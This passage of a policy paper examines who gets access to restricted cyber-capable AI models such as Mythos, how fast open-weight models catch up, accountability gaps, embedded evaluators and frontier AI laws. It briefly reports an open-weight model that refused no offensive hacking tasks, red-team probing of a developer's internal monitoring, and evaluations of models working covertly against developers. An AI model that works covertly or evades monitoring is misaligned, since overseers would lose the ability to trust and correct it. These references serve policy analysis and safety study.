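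There is no public evidence that any African institution had Mythos Preview in Glasswing's first months. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a June conference in Addis Ababa, Gorsky (2026) found no African government, operator or university among the programme's published members. The paper wrongly dates the programme to autumn 2025. Its finding covers only members whose names were public, and some of the 150 organisations that joined in June could be African. Gorsky argues that no African government policy could have secured access, because the decision belonged to a private company in the United States. International law determines whether an excluded state has any legal claim.

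Gorsky also describes how one exclusion can lead to another. The Chinese company Huawei, which built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks, cannot use Anthropic's models. An African operator with access could scan its own software but would still depend on Huawei to repair the equipment it runs on. The operator might also struggle to find people to do the work. In 2023, the latest year with national figures, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals, compared with 482,985 in the United States.

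### How long the head start lasts

An excluded organisation no longer needs a developer's approval once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Several groups have since measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

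AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the leading open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

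In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Estimates of the lag in general ability are shorter. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks these releases, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka counts only closed models on general sale, so the wait for an open-weight model that matches a restricted one would probably be longer.

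If Epoch AI's figure held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early October and early November 2026. Those dates are only a rough guide, because Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump. AISI cautioned that its own estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, and Epoch AI also judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

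The excluded have a weaker complaint when the lag is short, because waiting half a year is easier to accept than a permanent bar. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that these capabilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users. The alternative is also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the older Claude models that it roughly matched. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that unpredictable American decisions about access were already pushing users towards Chinese models.

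Attackers get an open-weight model on the same day as defenders, and it may not refuse to help them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The months before such a release are therefore the only time when defenders have a tool that most attackers lack. If that lead lasts half a year, an organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June instead of 7 April lost more than a quarter of it. If it lasted five years, the same eight weeks would hardly matter. A shorter lead means that exclusion ends sooner, but also that each month of exclusion takes up a larger share of the lead.

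After a flaw is found, software makers often have 90 days to prepare a fix before the details become public, and users then have to install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and that it did so for six releases of the browser. So an organisation that updates its software slowly can be at risk even after a maker with early access has found and repaired the flaw.

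Publishing the weights also does not put every organisation in the same position. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading one. Most institutions would have to rent the larger models from a cloud provider, and so send details of their own weaknesses to another company.

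## The accountability gaps, and the case for leaving the choice to companies

An accountability gap exists when a decision affects the public and nobody outside the organisation that made it can demand an explanation, a review or a change. Restricted releases leave such gaps at all three stages: production, allocation and deployment.

An invented example shows what the gaps mean for one organisation. A company of 30 people outside the United States maintains the software that 40 hospitals use for patient records and prescriptions. The software is proprietary, and the company wants a restricted model to find flaws in it before attackers do. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They expected hospitals to be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue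 dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### Production: unreleased models and the December disclosure

No general rule requires developers to tell the people at risk what an unreleased model can do. Some laws require reports on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither California's statute nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about that use the reports should include.

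Outsiders can remain unaware of a capability for months. For example, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to keep that model in-house for months longer.

A more serious case came to light on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.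 They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI in private since the summer that their work on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption was moving much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

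The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, and the official messages differed in tone. The NSA called them, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Other governments depended on what Washington passed on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Its chief technology officer confirmed the discovery was valid, declined to identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

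The maintainer therefore knows that some cryptography in use is weak, but not whether its hospitals rely on it. The three US agencies listed healthcare among the critical sectors and promised to get infrastructure providers the information they need, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). But they aimed to upgrade American infrastructure, and they published no technical details. The maintainer can ask its own country's cyber agency, which may not know or may not be free to say.

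The maintainer can also start moving to the post-quantum standards without knowing which algorithm is at fault, so the secrecy harms it less than it might have. But it has little guidance on how fast to move. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, while the British agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be moving faster because they have unusually valuable secrets and plenty of engineers, but the maintainer can't find out whether that is the reason.

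Withholding the details was probably right, since publishing them could have helped attackers. Anthropic had been more open in July, when the findings put no system in use at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing harmless findings and holding back dangerous ones is a sensible policy. The accountability gap is that two companies and one government decided what everybody else would learn and when. Their joint statement cites no law that required the companies to report anything.

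### Allocation: the maintainer's applications

A developer has no general duty to publish its access criteria, explain a refusal or give the refused organisation a hearing. The table lists the main points at which the maintainer could have failed to get a restricted model in 2026.

| Point of refusal | Why the maintainer may fail | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | There is no general application form, and the separate scheme is for open-source software | Write to Anthropic or find somebody with influence there |
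| Glasswing's expansion, June | An attack on the code of 40 hospitals would probably affect far fewer than 100 million people | Nothing formal; it may never learn whether Anthropic considered it |
| Anthropic's Defense Access, from October | Anthropic is not satisfied with its identity, its work or its security | Apply again after seven days, to the same company |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | It lacks the required proof of expertise or authority, or the required security controls | Obtain the missing proof or controls and reapply |
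| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic or the US government has doubts | Reapply, perhaps without knowing which of them objected |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | The programme does not cover its region, or the eligibility check fails | Contact support staff, who cannot reverse the result |
| Google's Fairwind Program | It has no Google Cloud account team, or fails an undefined test of its ethical record | Become a customer, or ask the account team to try again |
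| A security product built on a restricted model | The developer has not approved such a product | Use a public model, or wait for an open-weight one |

At the first two points, the maintainer had no decision to challenge because nobody had invited it to apply. By October, it could submit evidence and expect an answer. This was an improvement, and no law required Anthropic to make it. But the maintainer can't show that a refusal was mistaken if it doesn't know the reason.

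It also can't tell whether commercial interests played a part. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Google also sells competing models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and so compete with security firms that Anthropic left out. Partners also become paying customers once their free credits run out. No public evidence suggests that any of these ties decided an admission, and the makers of very widely used software were an obvious group to start with. But US federal officials must generally stay out of decisions that affect their own finances, and no equivalent rule covers a developer that chooses among its investors, its customers and their rivals.

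### Deployment: who could stop a general release

When a developer plans to release a model to everyone, the maintainer would instead want a few weeks' notice, or a delay, so that it could repair its software first.

Just Security's remark that no government could have stopped a release no longer holds for the United States. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't name the models or the legal power, if any, behind these decisions, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer may now face an official who can refuse a release, but the maintainer can't put its case to that official and may never learn that a review took place.

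A general release can help the maintainer as well as harm it. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, the maintainer could finally use a model of that class, although safeguards blocked some of its intended work. It got the model on the same day as everyone else, so it had no head start. If a developer publishes the weights instead, a government that objects afterwards is too late to stop the release.

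### Why critics see a problem for public law

Just Security's central argument is that although Anthropic chose restraint, another developer with the same capability might prefer a fast and broad release, and the public would again depend on that developer's goodwill. Just Security also observed that the US government had come to rely on a company it was openly in dispute with.

Goodwill may also weaken under commercial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so a company that holds back may lose its position without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share listings of potentially record size in September while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. Yet OpenAI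 announced that week that it would at first limit Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. Commercial pressure does not always stop a company from restricting access, and a reputation for caution may even help it with investors.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) is about who gains from AI, who loses and who decides. Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, argues that power is gathering in a few technology firms whose influence now rivals that of states, and warns of a "digital oligarchy". The paper was written ten months before Glasswing and concerns the whole industry. Later events only partly support its argument. In June 2026 a single US directive cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, which showed that the company was less powerful than its own government. The comparison with states works better for the small country whose hospitals use the maintainer's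 software, because that country has far less power over a company in California.

### The case for private choice

One argument for leaving the choice to companies is that a restricted release helps some people without harming anyone. Businesses may usually choose their customers, and nobody is normally entitled to buy what a company won't sell. Glasswing took nothing away from the maintainer, which had no such model in March either. The maintainer may even have benefited, because partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation could repair software that runs on its hospitals' computers.

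That argument works well for most products, because a refused customer can go elsewhere and the refusal affects few other people. The maintainer can try OpenAI or Google if Anthropic refuses, and this competition is a check that a single state licensing office would not provide. But there are few suppliers, and the patients whose records are at risk have no dealings with any of them.

Another argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they know their models best, which Wang (2026) sets out in *Final Authority in AI Governance* before criticising it. The company that trains a model usually knows more than its users about how to test it, how its abilities grow with scale and the warning signs of a catastrophe. A regulator would have to get most of this knowledge from the developer. The developer can act before a dangerous ability spreads, and may prevent a reckless release that users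 could not have detected in time.

Wang accepts that such knowledge justifies strong control by developers over the release of dangerous capabilities, but objects to extending that control to what organisations do with AI in their own work. Wang calls this "authority without consequence", because the developer neither knows the local circumstances nor answers for the result. An access decision has elements of both. Anthropic knows better than anyone what Mythos can do to a piece of software, but it knows no better than the maintainer of a hospital's prescription system how many wards would stop working if that system failed.

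Companies can also act faster than most public bodies, few of which could run a consultation in the one day that OpenAI took to restrict Astra in August. Delay would hurt applicants too, because a 60-day hearing would use up a third of a restricted model's six-month lead over open-weight models.

This is a good reason to let the company decide first in an emergency, but a weaker one for having no review later. Anthropic had eight weeks between Glasswing's launch and its expansion, and six months before it moved existing members into its top tier. A reviewer could have examined the earlier choices in that time without delaying any urgent decision.

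The most serious objection concerns a duty to supply. Every new user is another possible source of leaks, and reports of unauthorised access to Mythos emerged within weeks of its launch. If the maintainer could force a developer to grant it access, a criminal group posing as a maintainer of hospital software could try to do the same. A court could later correct a wrongful refusal, but it might be unable to undo the damage from wrongly granting access. Giving detailed reasons for refusals could also help impostors pass the next check.

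A legal right of access would therefore be dangerous, but critics could ask for less. Developers could publish their criteria, give applicants a short reason for each decision, and allow an independent review, without being obliged to give anyone access. The reviewer could see the sensitive evidence in confidence and give the applicant only a summary. Even a summary would reveal something, though, and each review would take skilled people away from other work.

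Defenders of private choice can also fairly question whether public authority over AI would be any better. It might look less like the FDA than like the NSA's hidden reviews, although VandeHei, who revealed those reviews, judged the handling of the cryptography discoveries to be smart and proactive. The joint statement says that companies that look for weaknesses early give defenders time, and that restricting legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. Regulators may also not use the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want outsiders to have the authority to stop a developer, recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

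### Outside evaluators as a private check

Developers can reply that independent experts already check them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the missing text.

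The arrangement addresses a difficulty with public disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Such access can be productive. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

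OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details about two of them. The table shows what the evaluators at both companies examine.

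| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
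| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's terms for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when a redaction or a missing confirmation limits its conclusions.

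Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported these criticisms and OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Both developers choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence.

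Some difficulties would remain even with better access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to verify. An AI evaluator often has to work out what the rules should be, unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed rules.

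An evaluator that finds something alarming can tell the developer and, within the agreed limits, the public. Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues say bank supervisors have three things that embedded evaluators lack. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor that disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance. It can also act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

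For the maintainer, the subjects the evaluators in the table are assigned to study matter more than the powers they lack. The evaluators examine how models behave, how dangerous they are and whether a developer's safeguards work. Their findings could lead a developer to delay a release or tighten its rules for everyone. None of the six assignments covers which users get access, so even an evaluator with every power of a bank supervisor could complete its work without asking why the company that keeps 40 hospitals' records had none.

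## Laws written for frontier developers: the European Union and three US states

The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at developers of frontier models. All four laws require developers to assess and report severe risks, and the EU can also have a dangerous model taken off the market. These rules may protect the company that maintains hospital software from what other people do with a model, but they do little to help it get access to a restricted one.

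### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable models of its time, with the potential to do serious harm across the EU. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little doubt that Mythos Preview would qualify, since the Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk.

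A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. Companies reserve computing power before they train, so the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of the total before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a model long before its release. But the notice mainly covers how much computing the developer will use and how it made the estimate, so it would not have revealed that Mythos could break into web browsers.

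The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic is a signatory. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory:

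- sets criteria for acceptable risk, and develops, releases or uses a model only if it judges that the model meets them;
- reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, normally by the time the model reaches the market;
- describes the versions of the model that it offers or uses, and how their safeguards differ;
- reports serious incidents within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

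The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as Just Security objected in April, but it now has to defend that judgement in writing to an office that can ask for more. The report must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision to go ahead. A developer that changed its plans after a review by the US National Security Agency would have something to report, although the code lets it redact whatever its own country's security laws require it to withhold.

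The code's examples of ways to reduce risk include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually. It gives no guidance on which users should come first, so Glasswing would have fit the description equally well if Anthropic had started with hospitals, banks or its own investors.

One provision of the code regulates who gets access to a model. After a release, a signatory must usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to assess their applications. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Critics of Glasswing want something similar for organisations that defend their own systems. But evaluators get access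 to study the model's risks, so a company that wants to repair its prescription software would not qualify.

The Commission's guidelines also include a rule against discrimination in open-source licences. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but only if they don't discriminate unfairly between users, for example by country of origin. They may still verify users' identities, and they may forbid especially dangerous uses if the criteria are objective. Models with systemic risk can't get this exemption, so the rule covers weaker models that almost anyone can download but not the ones to which developers restrict access.

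### Whether a few partners make a market

Most of these duties depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market. The current text of the Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as making the model available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge.

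The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require that the public can buy the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, providing remote access to a model through an API or copying it onto a customer's own servers counts as placing it on the market. The law firm Orrick reads them the same way in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), saying that the duties start when a model first becomes available in the EU. One business customer there is therefore probably enough to trigger the duties. Giving customers free usage credits or calling them partners makes no difference.

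It is harder to tell when Mythos Preview entered the EU market. All eleven named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most of the other members are unnamed. If a company in France or Germany was among the organisations that joined in June, the model was on the EU market by then, but outsiders can't check whether one was.

The table applies the definitions and the Commission's guidelines to the main ways of supplying a restricted model.

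| Situation | Is the model on the EU market? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the EU gets remote access | Very probably | Any commercial supply for use there counts, even if free |
| A US company gets access, and its engineers in Europe use the model | Probably | The place of use matters, not only the customer's address |
| A US company uses the model at home to repair software that it also sells in Europe | Probably not | The repaired software does not contain the model |
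| A US security firm builds the model into an AI product and sells it in Europe | Yes | The guidelines treat the model as placed on the market along with the product |
| An EU agency tests the model | Unclear | A public body's test may not be a commercial activity |
| Only the developer's own staff use the model | Disputed | The Act's text and the Commission's statements point in different directions |

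The case of the security product became more important in August, when Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into other companies' products. Under the guidelines, the developer is responsible for the model in that situation unless it has clearly excluded the EU. If it has, the developer's duties pass to the firm that sells the product in Europe, which may know far less about the model.

The Act also applies to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but CMS was unsure whether this would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but attacks computers there. That rule refers to AI systems, not models, so it is a weak basis for the duties described above. CMS also suggested that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the partners ran Mythos on working software for their own benefit, under terms that set a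 price once the free credits ran out, which looks much more like supply than testing.

Anthropic's June releases probably made the question less important. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and whatever its developer later makes from that run counts as the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model. If Anthropic offered Fable 5 in the EU, then on this reading the Act's duties to assess and reduce risk also covered Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, even if Anthropic sold only Fable 5 there. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

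### In-house use

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company builds into its own systems for purely internal use, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

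However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping at that stage. Orrick notes that the Commission promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that its guidelines contain no significant explanation.

Apollo Research worked through the arguments in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). It called the matter an open question and came down in favour of covering most in-house use. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

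1. Frontier developers rarely use a bare model. They build it into a larger system, for example one that writes code or runs experiments.
2. The Act covers an AI system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU.
3. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer puts it into service as part of such a system.
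4. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, because it covers only models that a company both develops and uses for that sole purpose. Research aimed at improving a product falls outside it.

The argument is weakest on geography, because a system used only by engineers in San Francisco has not entered service in the EU. Apollo replies that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe use the system or its output. The Act could then cover a developer with an office in Dublin, but a company could avoid this by keeping its most sensitive models in the United States.

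The unreleased models behind the December 2026 discoveries in cryptography may well have been in that position. If only American staff used them, most of the Act's duties probably did not apply yet. The AI Office might learn more later, because a signatory that brings a model to the EU must describe how it has used the model so far. But the code lets the company decide which details to include, and the company could remove some of them under the redaction rule if US law requires it to keep a discovery secret.

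### What the Commission can order

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Mythos Preview came too late to qualify for this transition period. The EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it did not affect the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

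Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also obtain access to the model and test it. If the test raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Both articles use the word "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

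Developers are well protected when the Commission uses these powers. An information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the Commission intends to reject a developer's arguments that its model doesn't carry systemic risk, the developer receives a draft of the decision and can see the file and respond. The final decision must include reasons. The EU's courts can review fines.

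The maintainer has no comparable rights, even if it is based in the EU. The Act lets "downstream providers", firms that have already built a general-purpose model into an AI system, complain to the AI Office about a breach. The maintainer has no model to build into a system, and refusing to supply one does not breach the Act.

Since August, the Commission has been able to stop the release of a model like Mythos on the EU market. Its powers mostly let it reduce access. It can demand the model for its own tests, but no provision expressly allows it to make Anthropic give access to a particular hospital, bank or software firm.

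### Enforcement since August 2026

The first dispute over access concerned the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In May 2026, thirty members of the European Parliament called for it to get Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, reportedly because of short notice. The Commission had not yet used its power to designate models as systemic risks, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once enforcement began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

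On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing. This was an agreement in principle, though some press reports treated it as access granted. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited an ENISA source as saying that nothing had been confirmed. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the agency had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab". ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

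The agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement with Anthropic. The new powers may have helped, since Anthropic handed over its model the month after they took effect. OpenAI's speed is weaker evidence of this, because it had already given the Commission access to another model in May, when nobody could have compelled it to.

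It is still unclear which version of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing and what would happen if it found a serious problem. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act, and it started with a team of 36. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and would use its formal powers if these did not resolve its concerns. Talks may well be quicker than a formal decision, but they give outsiders no published reasons.

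### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes more duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

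Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This last requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to addressing access. A company could satisfy it by stating that only approved partners may use the model, without explaining how it approves them.

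California's definition of deployment fits a restricted release better than the EU's. It covers making a model available for use by any third party, anywhere, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing clearly meets this definition, because the partners were using Mythos to secure their own code. Many of them had it for weeks before the launch on 7 April. If they were mainly using the model during those weeks rather than testing it, a public report was already due in March.

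SB 53 is also clearer than the EU Act about internal use, which it mentions explicitly. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. Their proposal would show who has access inside the company, but would not cover the choice of outside partners.

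New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to a November report by The Paypers. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and moved closer to California's, regulating disclosure rather than release. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

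The table compares the EU's rules with the two state laws on which Illinois's is closely modelled.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
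| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Can an organisation appeal if a developer refuses it access? | No | No | No |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. Outsiders' access to Mythos Preview, reported in April, would probably not have triggered California's deadline. The state's definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights if it leads to death or injury, and the outsiders reportedly used the model without taking the weights. Discovering a weakness in widely used cryptography is not necessarily a reportable incident under this definition either.

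CMS calls SB 53's maximum fine "hardly a major disincentive" and concludes that the decision to release remains broadly with the companies. The fine could still matter if a company cares about its reputation or if the state counts many violations. But a developer that publishes an honest report and then releases a dangerous model may not have violated the law.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

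Federal officials and members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

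In March 2026 the administration published a policy framework for Congress. Just Security criticised it for seeking to override state regulation while discouraging federal oversight of frontier development. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was not precise enough and said it would rewrite it. In early December 2026 California's law was still in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect within weeks.

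If Congress overrode these state laws without replacing them, the public would lose the safety frameworks and incident reports they require. The maintainer's chances of getting a restricted model would hardly change, because the laws don't entitle it to one now.

### Whether disclosure influences who gets access

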